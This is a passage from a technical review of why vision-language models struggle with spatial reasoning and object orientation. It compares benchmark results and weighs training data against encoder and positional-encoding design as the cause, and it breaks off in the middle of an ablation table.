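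*OneScene-Bench* (Suhas, Das and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 VLMs on pairs of real photographs and found a similar weakness. In one task, the model counts the objects of a given kind across both views. If one photograph shows chairs 1, 2 and 3 and the other shows chairs 2, 3 and 4, the right answer is four. Taking the larger of the two counts gives three and adding them gives six, so the model has to work out which chairs appear twice. The best model, Gemini 3.7 Flash, scored 50.0 per cent on questions of this kind and 81.5 per cent when both views showed the same objects, where a model can answer by counting only one photograph.

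Some models seem to use that shortcut even where it fails. On the harder questions, InternVL3.5-38B's answer matched the larger of its two separate counts 51 per cent of the time and their sum 11 per cent. Suhas and colleagues also compared three open models with and without reasoning before answering, and found that reasoning generally made counting worse.

Another test used pairs of photographs with a new object pasted into one of them. The two photographs then contradict each other only if the other one shows the spot where the object was added. The 12 models scored between 47.0 and 55.7 per cent at telling contradictory pairs from compatible ones, where guessing gives 50. Two of the models classified every pair as compatible.

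### Attempts to raise the SSoN score

Cao and colleagues tested several kinds of help on 100 of their questions. Most conditions changed only the input to GPT-6 Astra Pro. One kind of help, a "comparison strategy", was an instruction to anchor each view to fixed landmarks, match objects by their surroundings and check whether an object should be visible before treating its absence as evidence. Another was a reconstruction, for which GPT-6 Astra at its highest reasoning setting wrote and ran code to build a rough 3D model of the room. A third was the camera parameters, meaning the exact position, direction and lens settings the rendering software had used for each picture.

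| Help given | Correct, of 100 | Correct with a valid reason | Moved objects, of 20 | Turned objects, of 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24 | 12 | 2 | 2 |
| Comparison strategy | 40 | 23 | 4 | 3 |
| Strategy and a written description of the scene | 37 | 29 | 4 | 4 |
| List of the six possible edits | 44 | 32 | 6 | 3 |
| Strategy and list | 48 | 34 | 5 | 4 |
| 3D reconstruction | 47 | 34 | 3 | 3 |
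| Strategy and true camera parameters | 61 | 48 | 14 | 7 |

The first row probably makes the help look more effective than it was. The team chose the 100 questions so that GPT-6 Astra Pro had originally answered exactly 24 correctly, then used those answers as the baseline instead of running the model again. A second attempt with the original prompt might well have scored higher, since the model got 39.7 per cent on the full test. Comparing the new runs with each other avoids this problem.

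In that comparison, the camera parameters mattered most. Adding them produced 21 more correct answers than the strategy alone, ten of them about moved objects. With known cameras, a model can work out where a stationary chair should appear in each picture and notice when it isn't there. All 14 correct answers about moved objects came with valid reasons. The parameters helped less with turned objects, perhaps because the model still had to judge which way the object faced in every view, which was already hard with a single picture.

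The model's own 3D reconstruction worked well for missing objects and changes of appearance, with 20 of 29 correct, but barely helped with objects that had moved or turned. The model had to estimate the camera poses from the pictures, and a coarse reconstruction of a room can show that a lamp is missing but may not be accurate enough to show that a chair has turned by 45°.

The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 700 SSoN questions, using LoRA on the language model and freezing the vision encoder and the connector. They then tested it on 201 questions from rooms it hadn't seen. Accuracy rose from 21.9 to 33.3 per cent when the training examples gave only the letter of the correct answer, and to 41.8 per cent when they also explained what had changed and which views showed it. On questions about turned objects, accuracy rose from 23.9 to 32.8 per cent with letters alone and to 58.2 per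 cent with explanations.

This small model did far better on turned objects than GPT-6 Astra Pro, which had no such training. The test rooms were new, but the types of edit and the way of choosing distractors were the same as in training, so the model may have learned some patterns specific to the test. Its answers also depended on the order of the pictures: when the team presented each question in four different orders, the model trained with explanations got all four right only 11.9 per cent of the time, compared with 3.0 per cent for the model trained on letters alone. Always choosing the most common correct letter would have scored 29.4 per cent on the test questions, not far below the 33.3 per cent scored by the model trained on letters alone.

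Giving models the scene's geometry also helped on SpaceCast-Bench, a Zhejiang University test in which models predict spatial relations after an object moves or the whole scene turns. According to Leiphone's *VLM 在预测性空间推理上的缺口还有多大*, a November 2026 article in the Chinese technology press, the best of 21 VLMs scored 58.0 per cent and people scored 87.2. When the researchers supplied every object's position, size and orientation as text, closed models gained 30.7 percentage points on average and general-purpose open models gained 10.9. Pictures of the changed scene from an image generator helped less, because they often showed the change incorrectly. Both tests suggest that current models, especially closed ones, can do a good deal of spatial reasoning when they are given the scene's geometry.

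### Working out where the camera went

The relative pose of two cameras consists of a rotation and a shift. Two photographs alone can determine the rotation and the direction of the shift but not its length, because a small room seen from nearby can look the same as a large room seen from farther away. SpinBench tests a much simpler version of the problem, with multiple-choice questions about directions instead of angles and distances.

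Some of these questions show one object before and after it turns on the spot, and the model must judge whether it turned clockwise or anticlockwise as seen from above. With nothing else in view, an object that turns clockwise looks the same as a still object that the camera circles anticlockwise, so the question also tests whether a model can determine which way a camera moved. Other questions show several objects on a table, seen from the front. The model must either choose the photograph taken from a given side (left, right or back) or determine how two of the objects would be arranged when seen from that side.

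Zhang and colleagues report scores as Cohen's kappa, which is 0 at chance, 1 for a perfect result and negative below chance. On a two-option question, a kappa of 0.5 means 75 per cent correct.

| Task | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | InternVL3-38B | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find the one different car among four photographs | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Which way did the car turn? | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
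| Which way did the household object turn? | 0.12 | 0.06 | −0.01 | 0.93 |
| Choose the photograph taken from a new side | 0.22 | 0.12 | −0.04 | 0.86 |
| Say which object is nearer from the back | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.55 | 0.96 |
| Say which object is on the left from one side | 0.38 | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.89 |

Vision-language models recognise the same car from different angles about as well as people do, but mostly can't tell which way it turned between two photographs. OR-Bench found that they are similarly weak at judging how far an object has turned. GPT-5 averaged 78.5 per cent across all SpinBench tasks, compared with 91.2 per cent for people, although it failed some of the tasks almost completely.

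The last two rows differ because reversing the relation a model sees gives the right answer from the back but not from the side. From the back, near becomes far and left becomes right. From the side, depth becomes left or right, depending on which side the viewer is on. Suppose a can is at (0,3) and a box at (0,6), with the original viewer at (0,0) looking along (0,1). Someone on the left of the scene looks along (1,0), and their right-hand direction is (0,−1). The step from the can to the box is (0,3), and its dot product with (0,−1) is −3, so the box, which is farther from the original viewer, is on the left. From the opposite side, it would be on the right.

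When the original arrangement was described in words, so that models did not have to read it from the picture, GPT-5's kappa for views from the side rose only from 0.38 to 0.53, or about 76 per cent correct. Even with the description, four small models scored below 10 per cent on questions about the back view, as they would if they simply repeated the stated relation. Letting a model reason in writing sometimes helped a great deal. Without the description, it raised Cosmos-Reason1-7B's kappa from −0.35 to 0.30 on the back view, but the gain was much smaller on views from the side.

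Small open models can fail to match a picture even to a flat rotation of itself. In their study of rotated text and pictures, Wang and colleagues asked nine VLMs to pick out a picture's upside-down copy from four candidates. The models scored between 17.6 and 26.5 per cent, where guessing would score 25.

### Floor plans from apartment photographs

In Andon Labs' *Blueprint-Bench 2*, AI agents draw floor plans of 50 apartments, each from about 20 photographs. A random plan would score 0 and a perfect one 1. Gemini 4 Carbon scores 0.586, exactly the human score, but the human score comes from only 12 of the apartments, so the tie is less meaningful than it looks. GPT-6 Astra scores 0.497. GPT-5.5, the best model when the test came out in May 2026, scores 0.362.

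Half of the score is the Jaccard similarity between the room connections in the drawn plan and those in the true plan, which is the number of connections the two plans share divided by the number that appear in either. If an apartment has four connections and a model draws three of them plus a false one, the similarity is 3/5, or 0.6. Most of the rest of the score depends on the number of rooms and doors and how many doors each room has.

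The scoring also ignores rotation and reflection, so a mirror-image plan gets the same score as the correct one. In SSoN, a mirror-image room is one of the edits a model has to detect, and GPT-6 Astra Pro was about 31 points behind people on it. Drawing a floor plan also doesn't require a model to know which way a chair faces or whether a table has moved half a metre. A model can therefore match people at drawing floor plans and still make the errors that SSoN measures.

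Apartment layouts are also fairly predictable. Bathrooms often open off a hall, for instance, and agents can record such patterns in a notepad they keep from one apartment to the next. With 20 photographs, misreading one may do little harm. SSoN gives only four pictures, often including one meant to mislead, and its reviewers removed questions that a model could answer by simple object detection or by comparing nearly aligned images.

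The human baselines also differ, because people are slow and make mistakes when drawing a plan from a pile of photographs but find most SSoN edits easily. This may account for part of the contrast, but similar differences appear within *OneScene-Bench*, where the same models look at photographs from the same collection. GPT-5.5 scored 92.7 per cent when asked which of two objects was nearer to a third, but 38.5 per cent on counting objects across partly overlapping views and 54.3 per cent on spotting contradictions. General knowledge helps with the nearness questions. Qwen3-VL-32B got 63.7 per cent of them right without seeing any pictures, and 85.3 per cent with the pictures. Counting objects and spotting contradictions depend more on identifying the same object or place in both views.

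Gemini 4 Carbon wasn't among the models in the SSoN study, so its success with floor plans could partly reflect a more general improvement. The SSoN scores of OpenAI's models suggest that such improvements don't help every skill equally. Between GPT-5.6 Sol Pro and GPT-6 Astra Pro, accuracy rose from 24.8 to 64.4 per cent on mirrored rooms and from 58.4 to 92.1 per cent on swapped objects, but only from 6.4 to 7.2 per cent on turned objects.

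## The case that training data is the main cause

One explanation for this uneven progress is that models improve at whatever their training data cover, and the data contain little about which way things face. *SpatialVLM* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2024), an early statement of the general claim, proposed that VLMs reason poorly about space because of the datasets available at scale, not because of any basic limit in the architecture. Web captions rarely give depths or distances, and adding them by hand is expensive, so the Google team used other vision models to produce the missing labels, trained a VLM on them and measured the difference.

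### From web photographs to spatial questions

The labelling system first used CLIP to throw out images without a real scene, such as product shots, paintings and screenshots. Other models then found the objects in each remaining photograph, outlined them and captioned each one in up to six words. The captions had to be specific enough to tell objects apart, so "cake shaped like a house" was better than "cake". If two captions were still too similar, the system added a distinguishing phrase, but if more than two were too similar, it dropped those objects.

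Next, a depth-estimating model called ZoeDepth gave every pixel a distance in metres. Together with an estimate of the camera's field of view, this places each pixel in space. A pixel u columns to the right of the image's centre, at depth Z, lies

X = uZ/f

metres to the right of the camera's line of sight, where f is the focal length in pixels. Let f be 500. A mug 250 columns to the right of the centre and 4 metres deep is then 2 metres to the right. A lamp 100 columns to the left and 5 metres deep is 1 metre to the left, so the lamp is 3 metres to the left of the mug. Heights need one more step because the camera may be tilted. The system looked for a floor or tabletop and measured heights from that surface.

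The system used templates to turn these measurements into questions about one or two objects, such as how far the lamp is to the left of the mug. Each type of question had about 20 phrasings, and the system rounded distances roughly as people do. This produced two billion questions about ten million images, and half the questions had numerical answers. The spatial questions made up 5 per cent of the training tokens. The rest came from the data mixture of PaLM-E, an earlier Google model for images, text and robot control.

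### What the extra data changed

The most informative comparison is between SpatialVLM and PaLM 2-E, which have the same architecture and training procedure, except that PaLM 2-E was not trained on the spatial questions. Annotators wrote 331 test questions about relations, such as which of two objects is farther left, and 215 about distances and sizes.

| | PaLM 2-E | SpatialVLM | LLaVA-1.5 | GPT-4V |
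|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relations: correct (%) | 50.4 | 75.2 | 71.3 | 68.0 |
| Distances and sizes: gave a number (%) | 88.8 | 99.0 | 20.9 | 1.0 |
| Distances and sizes: between half and twice the true value (%) | 33.9 | 37.2 | 13.0 | 0.0 |

The new data raised the score on relations by 25 points with no change in architecture. This is good evidence that the architecture could learn these relations and that its usual training data had been the obstacle. But the test questions resembled the training questions, because the annotators worked from samples that the labelling system had generated. LLaVA-1.5 also came within four points of SpatialVLM without training on the two billion questions. Chen and colleagues suggest that this is because LLaVA-1.5 trained on captions tied to boxes around objects. If so, it also had an advantage in data.

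The result for distances and sizes is much weaker. SpatialVLM's gain of 3.3 points is about seven questions out of 215, which could easily be chance. The gain may also come only from giving a number more often. Among answers that contained a number, PaLM 2-E was in range 38.2 per cent of the time and SpatialVLM 37.6. The annotators' own estimates were noisy, so the test could have missed a modest improvement. Training the vision encoder as well did improve the most precise estimates.

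SpatialVLM's main text counts 38 types of question, but its appendix lists 43. Of those 43, 30 compare two objects: which is farther left, higher, nearer, taller, wider or bigger. The other 13 are about measurements, such as the distance between two objects or the height of one. None is about which way an object faces, its rotation or its pose, and "left" and "right" always mean the viewer's left and right. If someone turned the mug so that its handle pointed the other way, it would still be 2 metres to the right, with the lamp 3 metres to its left. A model could therefore do well on all 43 types without telling which way anything faces. SpatialVLM supports the data explanation for position and size, but that explanation needs separate evidence for orientation.

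### Spatial words in captions

Some of that evidence comes from how rarely captions use spatial phrases. Kamath, Hessel and Chang (2023), in *What's "up" with vision-language models?*, searched LAION-2B, a set of about two billion web images with English captions that developers used to train open versions of CLIP. After discarding non-spatial uses like "under $25", they found that only about 0.22 per cent of captions contained any of 12 common spatial phrases. "To the left of" appeared in 0.0005 per cent, or about 10,000 captions.

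People leave positions out of captions when they are obvious or unimportant. Readers already know that a house stands above the water, and someone captioning a photo of a whole kitchen has no reason to mention that the fork is to the left of the knife. When a caption does include a spatial phrase, its reference frame can be unclear. For example, "in front of the car" may mean nearer to the camera or ahead of the bonnet.

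Spatial words are more common in the conversations used later in VLM training. *Learning to Localize Objects Improves Spatial Reasoning in Visual-LLMs* (2024) found "left" in 2.02 per cent of 80,000 LLaVA training conversations and "right" in 6.25 per cent, although "right" often had another meaning, as in "right of way". Statements about which way an object faces are probably rarer than these words.

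To see what models learn from such data, Kamath and colleagues photographed household objects in sets of four arrangements, such as a mug on, under, to the left of and to the right of a table. Each model had to choose the caption with the right preposition for each of the 820 photographs. Two versions of CLIP scored 31.0 and 26.1 per cent, and the best of the 18 models scored 47.8. Guessing would score 25 per cent, and people scored 100. Most of these models rate how well a caption fits an image rather than write answers, so the test is more informative about encoders than about complete VLMs.

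One of the team's experiments supports the data explanation fairly directly. The word "background" appears in 0.84 per cent of LAION-2B captions, about 17 times as often as "behind". On photographs with one object behind another, two CLIP models trained on LAION averaged 52 per cent accuracy when the captions used "behind", barely above the 50 per cent expected from chance. They averaged 67 per cent when the captions used "in the background". The models had evidently learned something about depth, but associated it mainly with the more common word.

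Attempts to fix the problem with more data were less successful. The table shows how further training affected one version of CLIP's results on the team's own photographs and on two tests with pictures from COCO and GQA, both standard collections.

| Further training | Own photographs (%) | COCO (%) | GQA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.0 | 47.4 | 46.9 |
| 300,000 COCO and GQA examples, many of them spatial | 26.7 | 63.9 | 59.5 |
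| Four million LAION captions with spatial words | 33.1 | 46.0 | 47.6 |
| The same captions, plus copies with the preposition reversed | 29.3 | 44.4 | 46.5 |
| Guessing | 25.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 |

The COCO and GQA examples helped only with pictures from the same collections. The four million LAION captions changed almost nothing, perhaps because so many were ambiguous. The model could not fit the training set with reversed copies added, though these should have forced it to use the preposition. Its training loss stayed at about 5.0, compared with 0.01 without the copies.

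Kamath and colleagues conclude that CLIP narrowed the choice to the right caption and its reversed copy but couldn't tell them apart. By the usual formula, a model that split its probability evenly between those two captions would have a loss of ln 2, or about 0.69. The run's loss of 5.0 is far worse, so the training may have gone wrong. Hoehing and colleagues applied a similar idea to synthetic pictures with clear lefts and rights, and their CLIP learned the difference. The failure on LAION captions is therefore weak evidence that the architecture is limited.

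The team suggests that models need either a built-in bias towards spatial structure or denser supervision. Their example is XVLM, which was trained on boxes around objects as well as captions and did best among the models without task-specific tuning. Boxes are labels, so this example also fits the data explanation.

### When "left" has two meanings

More captions help little if they contradict each other. In *Learning Visual Composition through Improved Semantic Guidance* (2024), a reviewer checked 100 left–right labels from ARO, a widely used benchmark of relations and attributes, and judged 43 wrong or ambiguous. ARO is a test set, so this doesn't measure errors in training data, but it shows how unreliable such labels can be.

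Jung, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Is 'Right' Right?*, blame inconsistent labels for much of the trouble with orientation. They give examples from COCO and LAION of the mixed use of "left" that Hoehing and colleagues also noted, though they don't measure how common it is. This inconsistency could do more harm than random errors. When Chen and colleagues added random errors to the distances in robot training data, accuracy didn't fall, since errors in both directions tend to cancel out. But if half of all caption writers use the viewer's left for a person facing the camera and half use the person's own, a model can't learn which side "left" means, however many captions it is trained on.

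Jung and colleagues labelled each of 2,445 ImageNet photographs with one of eight directions, as seen by the viewer. They had a VLM write three training examples for each photograph. The first lists visible parts, such as headlights, before giving the direction. The second explains how the visible parts reveal the direction, and the third describes which way the object would have to turn to face the camera. The team fine-tuned three open VLMs on these 7,335 examples with LoRA, leaving the vision encoders frozen.

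They tested the models on EgoOrientBench, the benchmark whose all-or-nothing scoring Tasnim and colleagues criticise. It has 8,365 photographs, drawings and computer-generated pictures. The model chooses one of the eight directions, says yes or no to a suggested direction, or describes the direction in its own words for GPT-4o to mark. The table gives percentage scores before and after tuning.

| | Choose | Yes or no | Own words |
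|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 17.9 → 33.7 | 51.8 → 58.3 | 17.9 → 56.5 |
| mPLUG-Owl2 | 15.0 → 28.5 | 49.8 → 61.5 | 20.7 → 37.1 |
| InternVL2 | 16.5 → 31.4 | 57.7 → 61.4 | 39.6 → 48.2 |
| GPT-4o, not tuned | 41.1 | 76.2 | 72.3 |
| Most common answer every time | 20.3 | 50.0 | – |

These are large gains from a small dataset. Before tuning, all three open models did worse at choosing a direction than a rule that always gives the most common answer, and LLaVA-1.5 and mPLUG-Owl2 heavily favoured "front" or "front right". The encoders stayed frozen, so the gains came from better use of information they already supplied.

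But the gains were uneven. InternVL2 improved by only about three points at choosing a direction on the ImageNet photographs and the computer-generated pictures, where all eight directions are equally common. Most of its gain came from two collections, largely of drawings and paintings, where most objects face left, right or front. LLaVA-1.5 improved by 30 points on the ImageNet photographs but by 13 on the computer-generated pictures. Only 28 of the training photographs showed an object facing directly away, so the models had little chance to learn that view.

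The experiment also doesn't isolate inconsistent labels as the cause. It compares models with and without extra orientation data, so any reasonably accurate labels might have helped. A direct test would train two copies of a model on the same pictures, one with consistent labels and the other with labels that sometimes use the viewer's directions and sometimes the object's.

### Models that only estimate orientation

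The best support for the data explanation comes from specialist models, which combine standard transformers with many pose labels. *Orient Anything* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) started from DINOv2, a Vision Transformer trained on images without captions, and added simple linear layers that predict angles.

To label orientation, Gemini 1.5 Pro picked out the front of each of 55,000 upright objects from Objaverse, a library of 3D models. In a check on 300 objects, it was right only 44 per cent of the time from a single view, but 74 per cent when it could compare several sides. Accuracy rose to 86 per cent when the system also used the object's symmetry to narrow the options. A VLM that is bad at judging orientation can therefore still help to label it. Once the front is known, software can render the object from any viewpoint and calculate the angles exactly. Forty views of each object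 gave about two million labelled images.

The team then tested the model on 1,600 COCO photographs with eight possible directions. It was right 72.4 per cent of the time, although none of its pose labels came from real photographs. GPT-4o was right 45.8 per cent of the time and Gemini 1.5 Pro 32.0 per cent, while guessing would give 12.5 per cent. On five other collections of real images, however, the model's mean error in heading ranged from 30° to 68°.

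The specialist's output was also useful to a language model. The team gave the model the positions and orientations of objects as plain text and asked it 200 orientation questions, counting each as solved only if the answers for the picture and its mirror image were both right. The combination solved 51.5 per cent, while GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, working directly from the pictures, each solved about 33 per cent.

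*Orient Anything V2* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used generative models to make 600,000 new 3D objects. Its model started from VGGT, a transformer trained to estimate camera parameters and depth from photographs, and allowed symmetric objects to have several fronts. Accuracy on the COCO photographs rose to 86.4 per cent.

The role of data quantity in that improvement is unclear. When training started from VGGT, increasing the number of objects from 40,000 to 400,000 raised accuracy only from 74.6 to 75.4 per cent, but increasing it to 600,000 raised accuracy by another 11 points. The researchers credit more diverse data but don't explain the jump. On Objectron, a second collection of real images, the share of errors below 15° hardly changed. Something besides the number of objects may have differed between the runs.

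A very different method trained on much the same data does only slightly better. *Gen3DOrient* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) generates a rough 3D model of the object from the photograph, then rotates it until its features match those in the image. It scores 88.4 per cent on the COCO photographs. The small difference could mean that the data matter more than the method. But Gen3DOrient used Orient Anything V2 to set the orientation of its training objects, so it may also have learned some of that model's mistakes.

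### Whether the output and objective explain the success

Specialists differ from VLMs in more than their data. A VLM writes its answer in words, while Orient Anything produces 360 scores, one for each degree of heading. Its training objective also gives credit for near misses. If the true heading is φ, the target for each degree i is proportional to

exp(cos(i − φ)/σ²)

where σ sets the width of the peak, in this case 20° (about 0.35 radians). The target 10° from the true heading is 88 per cent as high as the peak, and at 90° it is almost zero. The cosine also takes care of the wrap-around at 360°. The usual objective for a language model has no such feature. As Liang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Comprehensive 3D Grounding*, point out, it treats each number token as a separate class, so a prediction of 89 when the answer is 90 may cost as much as a prediction of 10.

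The first Orient Anything study compared training objectives while keeping the data and encoder the same. The model scored 21.5 per cent on the COCO photographs when it had to output angles directly as continuous values, 66.9 when it had to pick one of 360 unrelated classes, and 69.9 when near misses earned credit. Pose labels are therefore not enough if the objective is badly chosen. But treating each degree as an unrelated class, which is close to what a language model does with number tokens, scored only three points lower than giving credit for near misses, so the lack of such credit is unlikely to explain much of the gap between VLMs and specialists.

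Liang and colleagues ran a similar test inside a VLM. They fine-tuned GS-Reasoner, a model for 3D scenes, on 718,000 orientation questions, first keeping its ordinary text output and objective. They then added special tokens, including separate ones for plus and minus so that the model would reverse directions less often, and finally a loss based on the angle between the predicted and true axes. The table shows the percentage of correct directions on the COCO photographs and the percentage of errors below 15° on two sets of scanned rooms.

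| | COCO photographs | ScanRefer rooms | ARKitScenes rooms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orientation data only | 60.1 | 63.1 | 43.1 |
| With special tokens | 62.2 | 65.2 | 48.2 |
| With tokens and geometric loss | 64.8 | 66.1 | 50.5 |

The changes to the output and objective added three to seven points, so an ordinary text answer can convey orientation fairly well after enough training. The main comparison doesn't include GS-Reasoner before this training, so the data's exact contribution is unknown. On a separate benchmark that neither version had trained on, the score on orientation questions rose from 30.0 to 40.0 per cent with the full modifications.

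GS-Reasoner isn't a typical VLM, because it can also take depth measurements as input. Without them, the share of its estimates that were off by less than 30° on one set of photographs fell from 60.8 to 52.3 per cent, so most of its accuracy didn't depend on depth input. On the COCO photographs, it was more than 20 points behind Orient Anything V2, a specialist model, although it had the harder task of finding the object in the full picture. It did far better than Orient Anything V2 on the scanned rooms, where it could combine several views.

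A model's earlier training can matter as much as the pose labels it gets later. Wang and colleagues trained the first Orient Anything on the same two million images, starting from each of three pretrained encoders, all of them Vision Transformers. On the COCO photographs, it scored 69.9 per cent starting from DINOv2, 57.3 from an encoder that had learned to fill in hidden patches, and only 49.3 from CLIP, which was pretrained on captions. The second version scored 86.4 per cent when it started from VGGT's pretrained weights, but 25.6 when it was trained on the same labels without any pretraining.

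## The case that the vision encoder and the handling of position are the main cause

Orient Anything performed poorly when it started from CLIP, which fits the rival explanation that the architecture is the main cause. Alam and colleagues point to two parts of the architecture: CLIP-style encoders and the flattening of a two-dimensional image into a one-dimensional sequence. On this view, the encoder gives nearly the same vector to images that differ in orientation, and the language model then loses information about where each patch was.

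### Images that CLIP barely tells apart

The claim about encoders goes back to Tong, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Eyes Wide Shut?*. They searched two large image collections for pairs that look different to people but almost identical to CLIP. A pair qualified if the cosine similarity between its two images was above 0.95 for CLIP's vectors and below 0.6 for those of DINOv2, which learns from images alone. They built a test from 150 of these "CLIP-blind" pairs, with a simple question for each image about a visible difference, such as whether a dog faces left or right.

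A VLM gets credit for a pair only if it answers correctly for both images, so guessing would score about 25 per cent. GPT-4V scored 38.7 per cent and LLaVA-1.5 scored 24.7 per cent. Four volunteers answered 95.7 per cent of the individual questions correctly, so on average they answered both questions correctly in at least 91 per cent of the pairs.

Tong and colleagues then sorted the differences into nine patterns, including orientation and viewpoint, and tested the encoders themselves. Each CLIP-type model had to match two images to two descriptions, with 15 pairs for each pattern. The table shows the percentage of pairs that each model matched correctly, for three of the ten models.

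| Pattern | OpenAI CLIP (0.4 billion parameters) | SigLIP (0.9 billion) | EVA02 (5 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orientation and direction | 13.3 | 26.7 | 13.3 |
| Viewpoint and perspective | 13.3 | 53.3 | 33.3 |
| Position relative to other things | 13.3 | 20.0 | 26.7 |
| Colour and appearance | 53.3 | 66.7 | 66.7 |

None of the ten models matched more than four of the 15 orientation pairs. EVA02 matched two, the same as OpenAI's CLIP, which has about a twelfth as many parameters. Many scores are below 25 per cent because a model that picks the same description for both images gets the pair wrong.

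To link these failures to VLMs, the team compared CLIP's score on each pattern with each VLM's score. The correlation was 0.87 for LLaVA-1.5 and 0.71 for InstructBLIP, both of which use CLIP-type encoders. This evidence is weaker than it looks because each correlation comes from only nine points. Bard and Gemini, which aren't known to use CLIP, also had correlations of 0.79 and 0.72, so some patterns may be hard for any model.

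Tong and colleagues also added DINOv2's vectors to CLIP's in LLaVA-1.5, which raised the score from 24.7 to 31.3 per cent, or by about ten pairs. They had chosen the pairs because DINOv2 could tell the images apart, so if CLIP's failure to do so were the only obstacle, the gain should have been much larger, unless the language model needed more training to use the new vectors. The score had risen more between the original LLaVA and LLaVA-1.5, from 6.0 to 24.7 per cent, with the same type of CLIP encoder and the same image size. LLaVA-1.5 had a newer language model and about four times as many instruction examples, though its score was still no better than guessing.

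### One summary vector or hundreds of patch vectors

A cosine similarity of 0.95 leaves room for a usable difference. For two vectors of length 1, the length of the difference between them is

√(2 − 2 × 0.95) ≈ 0.32

or nearly a third of the length of either vector. A later layer could learn to pick out that difference, even though it has little effect on the similarity score.

The team also measured something different from what a VLM receives. Li, Koh and Du (2024), in *Exploring How Generative MLLMs Perceive More Than CLIP*, point out that the similarity test used only CLIP's summary vector, a single vector for the whole image. LLaVA-1.5 discards that vector and uses the 576 patch vectors.

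Li and colleagues compared CLIP and LLaVA-1.5 on What'sUp, Kamath and colleagues' photographs of household objects. In one set, each pair of photographs shows an object to the left of another in one photograph and to its right in the other. CLIP matched both photographs to the right captions in 1.9 per cent of pairs. LLaVA-1.5, which uses the same encoder with the same frozen weights, did so in 93.2 per cent. When Li and colleagues retrained LLaVA-1.5 to use only the summary vector, it scored 8.7 per cent, while a version trained in the same way with all the patch vectors scored 68.9 per cent.

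The patch vectors therefore already contained information about left and right. Extra data didn't help CLIP to use it, as further training on LLaVA-1.5's data, with the encoder frozen, left its score at 1.9 per cent. These results support an architectural explanation in which the problem lies in how CLIP summarises and compares images, rather than in what the patch vectors contain. Kang and colleagues (2025) go further in *Is CLIP ideal?*, arguing that no CLIP-like set of vectors compared by cosine similarity can meet all the conditions that such tasks require.

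A single vector can still be enough if the model is given the question before producing it. Li and colleagues turned LLaVA-1.5 into a matching model that outputs one vector for an image and compares it with captions by cosine similarity. It got 95.1 per cent of the left–right pairs right with the question in the prompt and none without it.

What'sUp tests where objects are, so it can't show whether patch vectors also preserve the direction objects face. Gopinath and colleagues' probe recovered a cut-out's rotation from LLaVA-1.5's patch vectors to within three degrees, and *Readout Blindness* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2026) recovered left–right relations from frozen CLIP-type encoders without any training. However, LLaVA-1.5 still fails most of the CLIP-blind pairs, even though it uses patch vectors. In Li, Koh and Du's version of that test, it scored 36.0 per cent and CLIP scored 14.0. A method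 of choosing output words that puts more weight on the image raised LLaVA-1.5's score by about six points, roughly the gain Tong and colleagues got by adding a second encoder.

### Long image vectors and weak positions

The other half of the architectural explanation is how the model handles position after the encoder. LLaVA-1.5 arranges its 576 patch vectors in reading order and numbers them and the words as a single sequence. *Beyond Semantics* (Qi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this order matters by randomly shuffling the vectors just before they reached the language model.

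Accuracy fell only slightly, from 61.4 to 58.6 per cent on GQA, a general test with some spatial questions, and from 56.6 to 56.3 per cent on CV-Bench 2D, which tests counting and spatial relations. The team says the model treats an image as a "bag of tokens", a collection with no order.

But the encoder has already added its own positional encoding by that stage, so each patch vector may still indicate where in the image it came from, even after the vectors are shuffled. Qi and colleagues also retrained the model with all 576 vectors averaged into one, and scores on three benchmarks fell by at most 8.5 per cent. These benchmarks are therefore a poor test of whether a model knows the layout of an image.

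Their explanation for the weak effect of order is the length of the vectors. Image vectors entering LLaVA-1.5's language model had lengths between about 10 and 1,000, while word vectors had lengths between about 0.3 and 1. In attention, the score between a word and a patch is

s = |q| |k| cos φ / √d

where q is a vector computed from the word, k is a vector computed from the patch, d is the number of entries in each, and φ is the angle between them. RoPE's rotations change φ but leave the lengths |q| and |k| unchanged.

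Very long image vectors would give enormous scores, and words would attend to almost nothing but the image. Qi and colleagues argue that training counteracts this by pushing the scores for image vectors down, until each patch receives only a small share α of the attention. If only one patch's score changes with the angle, its share changes at the rate

∂α/∂φ = α(1 − α) ∂s/∂φ

The factor α(1 − α) is 0.25 when α is 0.5 and about 0.01 when α is 0.01, so the same change in position has about one twenty-fifth of the effect in the second case.

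The argument has two gaps. First, the last term, ∂s/∂φ, is proportional to |k|, so longer vectors make the score more sensitive to position, which could offset the smaller share of attention. Second, the language model in LLaVA-1.5 rescales every vector to a standard size before computing attention, which removes most of the difference in length. Length might still matter less directly, because each layer adds its output to the vector it received, and an output of ordinary size barely changes a vector a hundred times longer.

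The practical test is more useful than the derivation. Qi and colleagues retrained LLaVA-1.5 on its original data with the image vectors shortened to match the length of the word vectors. In another version, they also added features from earlier layers of the encoder, which tend to preserve more local detail. The first two rows of the table are averages over questions about simple coloured shapes.

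| Correct (%) | LLaVA-1.5 | Shortened vectors | Shortened vectors and earlier layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where in the picture is a shape? | 76.3 | 79.6 | 83.4 |
| Where is one shape relative to another? | 36.9 | 39.0 | 46.2 |
| CV-Bench 2D | 56.6 | 59.9 | 58.7 |

All three versions had the same training data, so the gains come from the design. But shortening the vectors added only two or three points, which doesn't suggest that length was the main obstacle. The earlier layers helped more with the shapes, probably because they preserve more geometry than CLIP's last layer. None of the questions was about which way something faces. The team also notes that long vectors might even help with three-dimensional tasks.

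### Removing position information from a working model

In *Why Do MLLMs Struggle with Spatial Understanding?*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025) used ablation (disabling part of a model to see what it can no longer do) to compare the encoder's positional encoding with the language model's. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the encoder and the language model both use separate numbers for rows and columns. The researchers shuffled these numbers or set them all to zero.

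The table gives percentage scores on What'sUp, on spatial questions about COCO photographs, on a test of attributes such as colour, and on azimuth transfer, a viewpoint task.

| Change | What'sUp | COCO | Attributes | Azimuth transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.7 | 87.3 | 90.8 | 27.3 |
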